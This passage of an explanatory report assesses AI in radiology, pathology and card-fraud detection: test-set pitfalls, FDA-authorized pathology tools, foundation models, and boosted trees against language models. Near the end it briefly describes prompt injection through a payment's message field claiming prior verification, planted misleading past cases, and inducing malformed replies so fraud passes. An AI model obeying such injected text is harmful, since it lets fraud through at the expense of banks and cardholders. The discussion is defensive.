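Radiologists may also lose skills they need when the AI is wrong or unavailable. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish colonoscopy study in which doctors who regularly used AI became worse at finding precancerous growths without it. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed, and it concerned a live procedure, not reading scans.

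### Why average scores mislead

Test sets with extra positive cases make alerts look more trustworthy than they would be in a hospital. The cases can also be easier to classify than those a hospital sees. The chest X-ray study by Haupt and colleagues excluded patients who had more than one of the three target findings, although heart failure often causes all three at once.

Conversely, a test set with very few positives can make a model look accurate even if it misses most of them. Only 7.4% of the central lines in the tube study were misplaced. Claude came out ahead in most statistical comparisons of position accuracy because it called almost everything normal, but it missed 98% of the misplaced lines.

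A test's labels matter as much as its mix of cases. Labels for large X-ray collections often come from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports. Suppose 100 patients have an effusion and the reports mention 90 of them. A perfect model would find all 100, and the test would count 10 of its correct answers as false alarms. Such a test cannot show that a model is better than the radiologists who wrote the reports, and a model scores higher if it repeats their mistakes.

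A model's scores can vary widely even between test sets from the same collection. The smaller MedGemma model scored 88.9 out of 100 on one test set from the public MIMIC-CXR collection and 40.5 on another. Each score is an average across five findings of the model's F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. A buyer who saw only one of these scores could badly misjudge the model's performance.

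An average also doesn't reflect how serious each miss is. In the Seoul study, CT showed 730 instances of the five most common findings, ten cases of miliary nodules and one of free air. A system that found all 730 common findings and none of the other 11 would have an overall sensitivity of 98.5%. Averaging the sensitivities for the seven findings would instead give 71%. Neither number reflects how much worse it is to miss free air, a possible sign of a burst bowel, than to miss mild emphysema.

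Reporting each dangerous finding separately avoids this, but it requires many more cases. A model that detects none of ten miliary cases could still have a true sensitivity of up to about 28%, and a single case of free air is almost no evidence of how often a model misses free air. Researchers would need about 47,800 patients to collect 100 cases of a finding that occurs in one of every 478.

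## Pathology: cleared tools and general models

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory mounts each slice on a glass slide and usually stains it with dyes that turn cell nuclei blue and the material around them pink. A scanner can then photograph the slide at high magnification to produce a whole-slide image. This image can hold billions of pixels and take up several gigabytes, too much for a neural network to process at once.

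### How software reads a slide

Developers cut the image into small tiles and discard those that show only background. A common tile is 224 pixels wide, which corresponds to about 0.11 mm of tissue. A slide can yield thousands of tiles, and a small tumor may appear in only a few.

The tiles have no labels of their own. The pathologist's report records whether a slide contains cancer, but not where, and marking every tumor by hand would take too long. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, multiple instance learning, which needs only one label per slide. An encoder turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its appearance. An aggregator then combines the embeddings into one answer for the slide.

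Averaging the tiles would work badly. If 5 of 8,000 tiles show cancer, the other 7,995 swamp them. The software could use the highest tile score instead, but then one pen mark mistaken for cancer could flag the whole slide. Many systems use attention, in which the network learns how much weight to give each tile:

z = Σₖ aₖhₖ, where aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here hₖ is the embedding of tile k, sₖ is a relevance score that the network computes from it, and z represents the whole slide. If the five cancer tiles each have a score of 10 and the rest have 0, those five get 93% of the weight. The network learns to give cancer tiles high scores because doing so helps it predict the slide's label.

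### Paige Prostate

In September 2021 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer on slides from prostate needle biopsies. The pathologist reads the slide first and then turns on the software, which reports whether the slide is suspicious. If it is, the software marks the most suspicious point. It does not grade or measure the cancer.

Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. In the main study, 16 American pathologists, two of them specialists in this area, each read 527 slides, 171 of which showed cancer. For each one, they recorded "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer for more information", then immediately looked at the slide again with the software's result. Deferrals counted as positive answers. The table gives the pathologists' averages.

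| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% |
| Cancer slides missed, out of 171 | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Benign slides called cancer or deferred, out of 356 | 41.1 | 37.4 |

The fall in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the small fall in false alarms was not. On most of the slides where the software prevented a miss, the pathologist changed "no cancer" to "defer", so the software's main effect was to prompt further tests.

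The benefit varied widely between pathologists. One generalist's sensitivity rose by 24 percentage points, while one specialist's rose by 0.6. Without that generalist, the average gain in specificity falls from 1.1 points to 0.2.

The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than the 7.3-point gain per slide. A patient often has 12 to 14 biopsy samples, so a cancer missed on one may be obvious on another. Pathologists in the study also could not order the extra stains they would normally use in doubtful cases. Nearly half the cancer slides had tumors no larger than 0.5 mm, which are easy to miss. No group took a second look without the software, so some of the gain may also have come from looking twice.

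In a standalone test on 728 slides, the software had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%. Its specificity was 96.7% on slides from the center that had supplied its training data, but 91.9% on slides from 217 other sites. According to the summary, blur, pen marks and other artifacts caused false alarms, and the sites' patients and slide preparation may also have differed. The choice of scanner also mattered. When operators scanned 36 benign slides on three scanners of the same kind, the software classified only 30 correctly on all three.

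### ArteraAI Prostate

ArteraAI Prostate is used after a pathologist has found prostate cancer. It estimates the risk that the cancer will spread to distant parts of the body within ten years and the risk that the patient will die of it. Doctors can use the estimates when choosing between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring. According to the FDA summary, the pathologist uploads the slides with the highest Gleason score, a grade based on how abnormal the tumor looks. The software then puts the patient in a low, intermediate or high risk category.

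Artera trained the model on data from clinical trials and other studies that included 1,133 cases of distant spread and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. To test it, the company used stored slides from 886 patients at three American sites. These are the results in the full decision summary that Innolitics reproduces:

| Category | Patients | Cancer spread within 10 years | Estimated risk of spread | Estimated risk of death from prostate cancer |
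|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% | 10.2% |
| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| All | 886 | 55 | 8.1% | 2.3% |

The estimated risks are higher than the raw counts suggest because they allow for patients whose follow-up lasted less than ten years.

The FDA granted the De Novo request in July 2025. The test measured patient outcomes, which are better evidence than agreement with an expert's reading. But only 13 patients died of prostate cancer, so the death estimates are imprecise. Only 72 patients were African American, and those in the low category had an estimated 9.0% risk of spread (confidence interval 1.3% to 26.3%), compared with 2.9% for other patients.

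The summary also doesn't compare these categories with the risk groups doctors already assign using the tumor's grade and stage and a blood test. It shows that the software can separate patients by risk, but not how much it adds to what their doctors know. The study also didn't test whether doctors who see the result choose better treatments.

### Virchow against Paige's own products

Paige and its partners also built Virchow, one of the best-known backbones for encoding tiles. Virchow has 632 million parameters and was trained on 1,488,550 slides from 119,629 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024, *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*).

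The training method, DINOv2, needs no labels and uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives altered and partly hidden versions of a tile and learns to produce the same representation as the teacher. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's past weights. After training on two billion sampled tiles, the network could turn any tile into an embedding of 2,560 numbers.

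Vorontsov and colleagues then kept Virchow fixed and trained an aggregator on top of it to detect cancer in any tissue. On 6,142 specimens covering 16 types of cancer, the detector's AUROC was 0.950, and for the seven rare types it was 0.937. At 95% sensitivity, its specificity was 72.5%, so a laboratory using that threshold would get false alarms on more than a quarter of its benign specimens.

The researchers also compared the detector with three of Paige's narrow products. The table shows the comparisons with statistically significant differences on the products' own test sets.

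| Task | AUROC, Virchow detector | AUROC, narrow product | Labelled samples of that tissue, Virchow detector | Labelled samples, narrow product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.980 | 0.995 | 2,829 | 66,713 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.992 | 1,626 | 44,588 |
| Large breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1,441 | 8,150 |

The narrow products did better on prostate and breast cancer, where Paige had by far the most labelled data. Given one benign and one cancerous prostate sample, the Virchow detector scored the benign one higher about 2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Paige Prostate. The Virchow detector came that close after training on less than a twentieth as many labelled prostate samples. It also did better on several rare variants of breast cancer, though there were few cases of each. A laboratory would have had little reason to switch for a common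 cancer, but the backbone could make it practical to build tools for cancers with few labelled slides.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Many of the researchers worked at Paige, and they compared AUROCs rather than results at a working threshold. The Paige Prostate model they tested was probably not the version the FDA had authorized, since the FDA summary lists only 33,543 training slides.

A pathologist reviewed the Virchow detector's errors on a separate set of slides. Tiny tumors accounted for 45% of the misses, and precancerous changes for 53% of the false alarms. But 11 of the misses (26%) were in specimens that contained more than a minimal amount of cancer, and the pathologist could not explain them.

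### Newer backbones and a narrow rival

H-optimus-1, which the company Bioptimus released in 2025, is larger than Virchow. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports that it has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on over a million slides covering 50 organs. Virchow2, a 2024 model, is the same size as Virchow but was trained on 3.1 million slides.

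H-optimus-1 is a leading successor, but there is no agreed best model. Matzko and colleagues cite a comparison of 19 backbones in which CONCH, trained on 1.17 million captioned images, did best and Virchow2 came a close second. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

Narrow systems remain competitive with these backbones. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tested GleasonAI, which grades prostate cancer using an encoder and aggregator trained together, on 10,366 biopsy samples collected from 1,028 Swedish patients between 1998 and 2015. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of aggregator on top of two general backbones, Virchow2 and UNI, using GleasonAI's training data.

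The general backbones caught more cancers in 17 of 19 regional comparisons, usually with more false alarms. GleasonAI agreed best with the reference pathologist's Gleason scores in 11 of the 19. Its agreement on grade groups stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across the 17 years (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while the general backbones did progressively worse on older slides.

The comparison isn't independent, because one of the paper's authors, Mulliqi, led the work that introduced GleasonAI. The researchers also kept the backbones fixed, and fine-tuning them might have narrowed the gap. The results still suggest that a laboratory with enough labelled slides for one task may be better off with a narrow model, particularly if it wants to use old samples.

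### Models that recognize the hospital

Hospitals prepare tissue differently and use different stains and scanners, so each hospital's slides have a distinctive look. A model can learn this look along with the signs of disease. If one hospital supplied most of the cancer slides in a training set, a classifier could score well by recognizing that hospital's slides, then fail on slides from other hospitals.

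*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used a "robustness index" to compare how strongly ten backbones group images by biology and by medical center. The index is based on which images a backbone places close together, and a value above 1 means that biology dominates. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, and only slightly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the medical center could be predicted from the embeddings with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

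The classifiers in this study used the hospital information encoded in their backbones. When they predicted the wrong type of cancer, the errors could be traced to similar-looking images of other cancers from the same center. A backbone can encode the hospital without causing errors if the classifier built on it doesn't use that information.

Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 backbones with a version of the index on which 1 means full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher. The researchers tried standardizing the slides' colors and statistically correcting the embeddings for differences between centers, but even together these did not eliminate the drops in performance.

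Another approach is to change the backbone. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned ten backbones to be less sensitive to such differences, and used a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centers. A better average score would not be enough to make a backbone safe, because site effects can still outweigh biology on individual images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored each image separately and found such images for every tile encoder it tested.

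### Pathology assistants and general chatbots

Pathology assistants answer written questions about a slide. Some, such as SlideChat, are specially trained on pathology images. Users can also put these questions to general models such as GPT-5, but a whole slide doesn't fit into one request, so someone has to choose which parts to send.

Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) show in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* how much a general model's accuracy depends on the way it is given tissue images. Earlier studies often sent the model about 30 small, highly magnified tiles, had it judge each one separately, and took a majority vote. The researchers instead sent 20 larger tiles at lower magnification in one request, which covered roughly 40 times as much tissue and let the model compare different areas. GPT-5's accuracy at naming the cancer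 type rose from 15.1% to 39.5%.

The table shows accuracy on a benchmark of 934 questions. GPT-5's second row shows its results with the best settings for each task, while Gemini 3 Flash was run with the same settings for every task.

| Model | Cancer type | Organ | Prostate cancer grade | SlideBench questions | Pathologists' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, earlier method | 15.1% | 38.1% | 21.5% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
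| GPT-5, best settings | 43.9% | 71.6% | 31.0% | 61.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.0% | 75.5% | 27.6% | 60.9% | 64.8% |
| SlideChat | 3.3% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 70.5% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 6.2% | 24.3% | 19.6% | 31.7% | 35.9% |
| PathAgent | 9.3% | 38.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% | 44.5% |

The general models beat the specialized assistants on everything except SlideBench, a set of questions from SlideChat's own developers. Choosing GPT-5's settings using the test questions somewhat inflated its scores. On a separate set of 185 slides, the new method raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at naming the cancer type from 32.5% to 55.9%, but GPT-5's only from 32.7% to 36.5%.

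These assistants are easy to beat, and the study included no classifier trained for a single task. No model scored above 31% on prostate grading, where guessing would score about 17%. Ji and colleagues cite a classifier built on the UNI backbone that reached an agreement of 0.946 on slides from the same prostate collection. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but there is little doubt that task-specific training helped. Newer versions of these general models may do better, but a laboratory would need to see their grading results before using one for grading.

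A model may also answer correctly without relying much on the slide. The public images could have been in its training data, or the wording of a question could reveal the answer. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) checks for this by giving 17 models the same questions with a blank image, the whole slide, or only the diseased area. A model that relies on the tissue should do better with the whole slide than with a blank image, and better still with only the diseased area.

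Decision models have reached pathology too. *PathoJev* (2026) describes one that learned from both whole slides and smaller regions of them.

### Why the FDA has authorized so few

AuntMinnie counted nine pathology devices among the 1,430 authorized by the end of 2025. Matzko and colleagues found only four that analyze whole-slide images, and one of those examines loose cells instead of tissue.

Pathologists can work from glass slides with a microscope, so a laboratory may have to buy scanners and storage before it can use any AI. Authorizations are also tied to particular equipment. The FDA authorized both Paige Prostate and ArteraAI Prostate for use with one Philips scanner, and Paige Prostate requires Paige's own viewing software. ArteraAI's change plan lets the company add other scanners if it validates each one.

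Pathology companies have also had few earlier devices to use as predicates, so Paige and Artera had to take the De Novo route. Once the FDA had created a regulation for ArteraAI Prostate, Artera could use the 510(k) route for a breast cancer product, which the FDA cleared in May 2026. Companies have not necessarily sought authorization for their newest models. Innolitics notes that PathAI has developed a pathology foundation model, but that the company's recent clearance covers only a slide viewer.

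The low count also leaves out tests that laboratories develop for their own use. US laboratories that do this are certified under the federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). The FDA issued a rule to extend its authority over these tests, but a court struck it down on the grounds that the tests are medical services, not devices. A laboratory can therefore build an AI model and use it on patients' samples without an FDA submission. It can adapt the model to its own scanner and stains, but doctors and patients have no FDA decision summary in which to look up the error rates.

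Britain also exempts tools that a health institution develops and uses in-house, but only if no alternative exists. Matzko and colleagues found more commercial whole-slide tools in Europe than in the United States, and they discuss at least nine. The small American total is therefore a poor measure of how many pathology tools exist or how many laboratories use them.

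## Fraud detection in payments

Banks, like pathology laboratories, can build and deploy AI models in-house without a product regulator's permission. When a customer pays by card, software estimates the chance of fraud, and the bank approves the payment, blocks it or sends it to an analyst. The customer is usually waiting at a till or on a checkout page, so the software has only a fraction of a second to make its estimate.

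### How a bank scores a payment

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes the system at a European retail bank that handles about 4.2 million card payments a day. The system has 200 milliseconds for each one. It first turns the payment into 87 engineered features, which are numbers and categories that people have designed to help reveal fraud. They cover:

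- the payment itself, including the amount, the currency and the type of merchant
- how far the payment is from the cardholder's home region, and whether it crosses a border
- whether the device is familiar and how the customer proved their identity
- the number of payments and total spending over the past hour, day and week, compared with the cardholder's usual pattern

A €60 purchase may look ordinary by itself but suspicious if it is the ninth in an hour. Only the last group of features can show this.

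Gradient-boosted trees, a type of narrow classifier, then turn the features into a probability. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is spending in the past hour over €500?", and ends in a number. The first tree makes a crude prediction, and training adds further trees one at a time to correct the errors that remain. The model adds up the numbers from all M trees and converts the total into a probability of fraud:

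p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)]))

x stands for the payment's features, and f₁(x) is the first tree's output. A total of −4 gives a probability of 1.8%, and a total of 1 gives 73%. If the probability is above the bank's threshold, the bank blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst, depending on the amount and the model's confidence.

Boosted trees take little compute to run. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), models with 500 trees took about a minute to train on a laptop and 3.3 to 4.5 microseconds to score a payment. That leaves nearly all of the 200 milliseconds for looking up the card's history and calculating the features.

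### Rare fraud and false alerts

Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the alerts are correct, even though the model wrongly flags just one legitimate payment in 200. Halving that false-positive rate to 0.25% would leave about 2,500 false alerts and raise the share of correct alerts to 26%. Catching every fraud at the original false-positive rate would raise that share only to 17%.

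At the European bank, where about 0.08% of payments are fraudulent, the same error rates would produce roughly 24,000 alerts a day, 21,000 of them false. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need 2,000 hours a day to review them. Banks therefore often decide first how many payments they can stop or investigate, and set the threshold to match. Researchers then report the share of all fraud found within that limit, for example among the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores.

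Judging a model by the number of frauds it catches can mislead, because some frauds are much larger than others. A model that catches nine frauds of $20 and misses one of $10,000 has 90% sensitivity but catches less than 2% of the fraudulent dollars. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) advises banks to test how many fraudulent dollars a model flags, separately for wires and for ACH, the American system for transfers between bank accounts.

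### Late labels and changing attacks

A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it and demands the money back (a chargeback), whereas a specialist can label a head scan on the day it is taken. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) points out that each business also has to collect its own labels before it can train a conventional detector.

Blocking payments creates a further gap in the data. The victim will probably complain if the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, but the bank may never find out that a payment it blocked was honest. It therefore has better evidence about the fraud it misses than about the honest payments it blocks.

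Fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection. Emily Sands of the payment company Stripe says in American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* that crooks are "constantly changing methods," and her answer is to retrain models quickly. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) followed a sample of real payments for nine weeks. Eight of the weeks had between 38 and 103 confirmed frauds, and the other had 235, most of them from one coordinated attack that used small payments. Over the nine weeks, boosted trees retrained every month caught 4.1 percentage points more of the fraud than trees trained once.

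### Models trained on transactions

Two kinds of general model can do some of this work. A transaction model learns from payment records and returns a score. A text language model, such as GPT or Claude, reads a description of a payment or the file an analyst opens after an alert.

Stripe announced in 2025 that it had trained a transaction model on tens of billions of payments. Its first published result was on card testing, in which criminals check which stolen cards still work. Stripe said the model had raised its detection rate for these attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview page, gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after, so the share of missed attacks fell from 41% to 3%. These are company figures, and a detection rate doesn't measure how many legitimate payments the model blocked. Card testing may also be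 easier to detect than other fraud because one attack produces many similar payments.

Stripe's model uses the same kind of network as a chatbot but treats payments as their own type of data. To score one payment, it needs the recent activity of the buyer, the card, the device and the merchant. Gautam Kedia, who leads Stripe's applied machine learning, told The Stack that it "wasn't obvious" the approach would work. Payments come in sequence and have structure, as words do, but they have fewer distinct "tokens" and fewer grammar-like rules.

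Pretraining a transaction model, like pretraining a backbone on scans, requires no labels. *CADENCE* (2026) describes two examples. Visa's TREASURE learned from six billion card transactions by predicting details of each cardholder's next one. PRAGMA, from the financial company Revolut, learned to fill in hidden parts of 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. According to *TREASURE* (2025), Visa's model also uses card network signals that an earlier model of this kind left out, such as the code a bank sends when it declines a payment. After pretraining, a company can fine-tune such a model on known fraud.

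Mastercard has similar plans. Flinter (2026) writes in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* that the company's current fraud models often flag rare, expensive purchases such as wedding rings, and that in experiments the new model was better at recognizing legitimate ones. Mastercard also runs thousands of separate AI models for different markets, uses and customers, and hopes to need far fewer. For security, however, it plans to combine the new model with the existing ones. Visa likewise presents transaction models as a way to "accelerate and amplify" traditional fraud models.

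JPMorganChase has gone further by building one model to detect fraud, predict whether a payment will be authorized, and decide when to retry a failed one. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that the model improved fraud detection by up to 85.5% for cards and by 27.4% for ACH, compared with the bank's task-specific models. These figures also come from the company. If the card figure means that the new model caught 85.5% more fraud, the old one must have caught less than 54% of it, because the same increase from 54% would exceed 100%.

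### A randomized test on live payments

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative test by the payment company Ant International. From June to October 2026, the company randomly assigned live card payments to its new transaction model, to boosted trees that it refits periodically, or to an older neural network.

For the first eight weeks, the three systems scored payments but did not block any. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.8% of those that later proved fraudulent, compared with 16.5% for the older network and 7.4% for the trees. All three figures are far below the 90% in the worked example, which assumed a slightly larger share of flagged payments.

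Each system then decided for ten weeks which 0.5% of its payments to stop. Chargebacks with the transaction model, as a share of the money processed, were 28% lower than with the trees (26% after adjusting for payment dates) and about 18% lower than with the older network.

Han and colleagues give more prominence to a 37.9% cut in losses over the whole four months. But the systems blocked nothing for the first eight weeks, so the later results better measure what the model achieved. Those results are provisional because the researchers counted chargebacks recorded by October 25, only 11 days after the last payment in the test, and many disputes take longer than that. The researchers were all Ant employees or interns, and they did not publish the model's full design.

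The transaction model is much slower than boosted trees but fast enough to fit within the 250 milliseconds the company allows for the whole decision. Fetching the payment history took 50 to 60 milliseconds, and scoring then took an average of 47 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

Pretraining helped most where fraud labels were scarce. Ant's Hong Kong business had only 732 positive examples for training. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained model caught 27.8% of fraud within a 0.5% budget, while the same network trained from scratch on all the labels caught 10.4%. However, large networks usually need many examples, so boosted trees might have been a stronger baseline than the network trained from scratch.

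On IBM's synthetic card data, the transaction model caught 83% of fraud within the same 0.5% budget, nearly three times its rate on Ant's live payments. Banks should therefore be wary of accuracy figures from synthetic data.

### Text language models against boosted trees

Text language models do badly when they see only a raw payment record. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, tested six open models on samples of 8,000 payments from each of four public datasets. To help the models, they then used software to pick out the ten most informative features for each payment and add 20 similar past payments, each labelled as fraud or not.

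The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. XGBoost is a widely used boosted-tree program, and TabM is a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Best language model, payment only | Best language model, with past cases | XGBoost | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CCFRAUD (simulated) | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
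| IEEE-CIS | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| PaySim (simulated) | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The language models never beat TabM, even though the comparison favored them by using the best of six models for each dataset. The PaySim sample contained only 13 frauds, and the models often copied the most common label among the similar cases. However, two of the datasets had hidden feature names, so the models could not apply knowledge of payments.

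*SR-Fraud*, a 2026 study by the same researchers, Tan and Ma, at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is a better guide because it used real payments and stronger models. The test set had 16,140 payments that earlier checks had let through, 813 of them fraudulent. The researchers kept every fraudulent payment but only some of the legitimate ones, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct in practice than in the test.

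The researchers compared language models with CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, which used more than 100 features. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the current payment, it caught 21.6 percentage points less of the fraud than trees trained once. When it was also given up to 15 of the customer's recent payments, it caught 5.0 points more than the trees. The history had to be the customer's own. In a test on customers with at least three earlier payments, the model blocked 60.6% of payments when it was given a stranger's history.

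Tan and colleagues then added a weekly update in which a language model suggested rules based on confirmed errors, and ordinary software accepted only those that worked on past data. The full system caught 12.3 percentage points more fraud than the trees, but it also blocked 6.1% of payments, compared with 5% for the trees. For a fairer comparison, the researchers retrained the trees monthly and let them block exactly as many payments. The language-model system's lead fell to 3.7 points, with a confidence interval from 2.8 points worse to 10.4 points better. It also had no significant advantage in the share of alerts that were right or the share of fraudulent money caught.

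The system had one clear success, against the coordinated attack in week eight. With the number of blocks equal, it caught 34.5 percentage points more of that attack than the trees trained once, while retraining the trees monthly gained only 10.2 points. The language model had seen no labelled examples of the attack but could compare each payment with the customer's recent activity. One attack is weak evidence about the next, but retrained trees are slow to catch this kind of fraud because labels arrive late.

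The language model took 1.45 seconds on average to make a decision, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the tree-based models. Letting it reason step by step raised the typical time to 47 seconds, far too long for a customer at a till. A call to Sonnet 4.6 cost 1.8 cents. At that price, the European bank would pay about $76,000 a day to check all 4.2 million payments, but only about $380 to check the riskiest 0.5%.

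When the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, without the weekly rules, the share of fraud caught fell by 22 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also caught less fraud than their predecessors. New instructions or a different threshold might recover some of the loss, but a bank that upgraded without testing would have let more fraud through.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, on about 4,000 payments. It performed about as well as the full system, answered in 0.74 seconds and could run on one graphics processor costing $34 to $54 a day. However, it would need more training to keep up with new kinds of fraud.

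### Reviewing and explaining alerts

Fast decision trees screen every payment. Language models are slower and cost more to run, so they usually check only the payments that the trees flag as risky or ambiguous. Some of these checks happen before the payment goes through, as in *SR-Fraud*. In other cases, the language model helps an analyst who spends minutes on each alert, so a delay of a second or two hardly matters.

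An alert file may also contain messages, merchant descriptions and notes. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) calls conventional models' inability to understand text a "significant blind spot". Analysts also want reasons, but a tree model outputs only a number.

*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a way to explain why a payment scored higher than a similar earlier one, a question analysts often ask. Ordinary software finds comparable payments and calculates SHAP values, which divide a model's score among its features. A language model uses both to write an explanation, and a fixed program checks it against the recorded evidence before the analyst sees it. Such a check can catch an invented amount more easily than a poor inference from correct amounts.

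The benefit of a good second stage could be large. Suppose a language model reviews the 5,895 alerts in the worked example and correctly dismisses 80% of the false ones, but also dismisses 5% of the real ones. Analysts would get 1,854 alerts, of which 46% would be real fraud, up from 15%. But the model would have dismissed 45 frauds that the first stage had caught, lowering overall sensitivity from 90% to 85.5%. A bank would not notice these missed frauds if it measured only the time its analysts saved.

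Explanations can also sound convincing when they are wrong. In the 2025 study, the open model GPT-OSS-20B rated a fraudulent $12 payment low risk, partly because the amount was small and the Gmail address common. When given similar past cases, it rated the payment high risk and cited the same small amount and Gmail address as signs of fraud. An analyst who saw only the first explanation might well have accepted it. Tan and colleagues warn that such explanations do not show what caused the model's answer, and that their confident tone may lead staff to trust them too much.

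Fraudsters can also try to manipulate a language model through the text it reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster might write in a payment's message field that the bank has already verified the transaction. *SR-Fraud* gives the model only selected fields and presents them as data instead of instructions, which its developers say reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If a model relies on past cases, an attacker might also plant misleading examples among them.

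If the language model's reply is in the wrong format and the software can't find a risk level in it, *SR-Fraud* lets the payment through. This protects honest customers when a reply is faulty, but an attacker who learned how to cause faulty replies could get fraudulent payments through.

### How US banks validate their models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their own models. This guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7, was the main US document on the subject until April 17, 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

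The new guidance, summarized in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, including boosted-tree fraud scores. It excludes fixed rules that don't use such theory, like blocking a card after five wrong PINs.

Validation has two main parts. In the first, a bank checks a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and data suit its purpose. For a fraud model, this might include checking that no feature uses information available only after the payment. In the second, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, which for fraud means waiting for chargebacks. The guidance also covers monitoring, responsibilities within the bank, and models bought from other companies.

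The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers the tree-based models that raise an alert but not the language model that reviews it. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Until the agencies issue something more, bankers must sort out many of the questions themselves, as American Banker (2026) notes. Banks can still voluntarily apply the guidance's checks to language models.

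Transaction models are harder to classify. Mastercard calls its model generative AI, but a fraud score from such a model is a quantitative estimate of the kind the guidance describes. A bank would be wise to validate that score like any other fraud score, whatever the supplier calls the technology.

Unlike a medical device maker, a bank can introduce a fraud model without a regulator's review and retrain it every month, which makes sense because attacks change quickly. It can also measure losses in money and randomly assign live payments to competing models, as Ant did. But banks don't have to publish anything like an FDA decision summary, so a customer whose card keeps failing can't look up the model's error rate. Even *SR-Fraud* reports accuracy only as differences from boosted trees, so readers can't tell what share of the fraud either system caught.

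## Whether failures can be predicted

A bank or hospital can use a measured error rate to estimate roughly how many mistakes its software will make, but not which payments or scans it will get wrong. A system's failures are predictable if its users can say beforehand which inputs it will get wrong, what kind of error it will make, and how often. Suppose software that flags bleeds on head scans misses 5% of them. If almost all the misses are thin bleeds along the inside of the skull, a radiologist can check there with extra care, but if they could be anywhere, she knows only how often the software misses a bleed.

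Some narrow classifiers have failed in ways that their developers hadn't thought to test, although defenders often say that these tools fail predictably and that general models do not. OsteoDetect does fail predictably. In testing, it raised more false alarms on wrists that had had surgery, but its developer, Imagen, knew this only because it had scored those wrists separately.

### Detectors that learned the hospital

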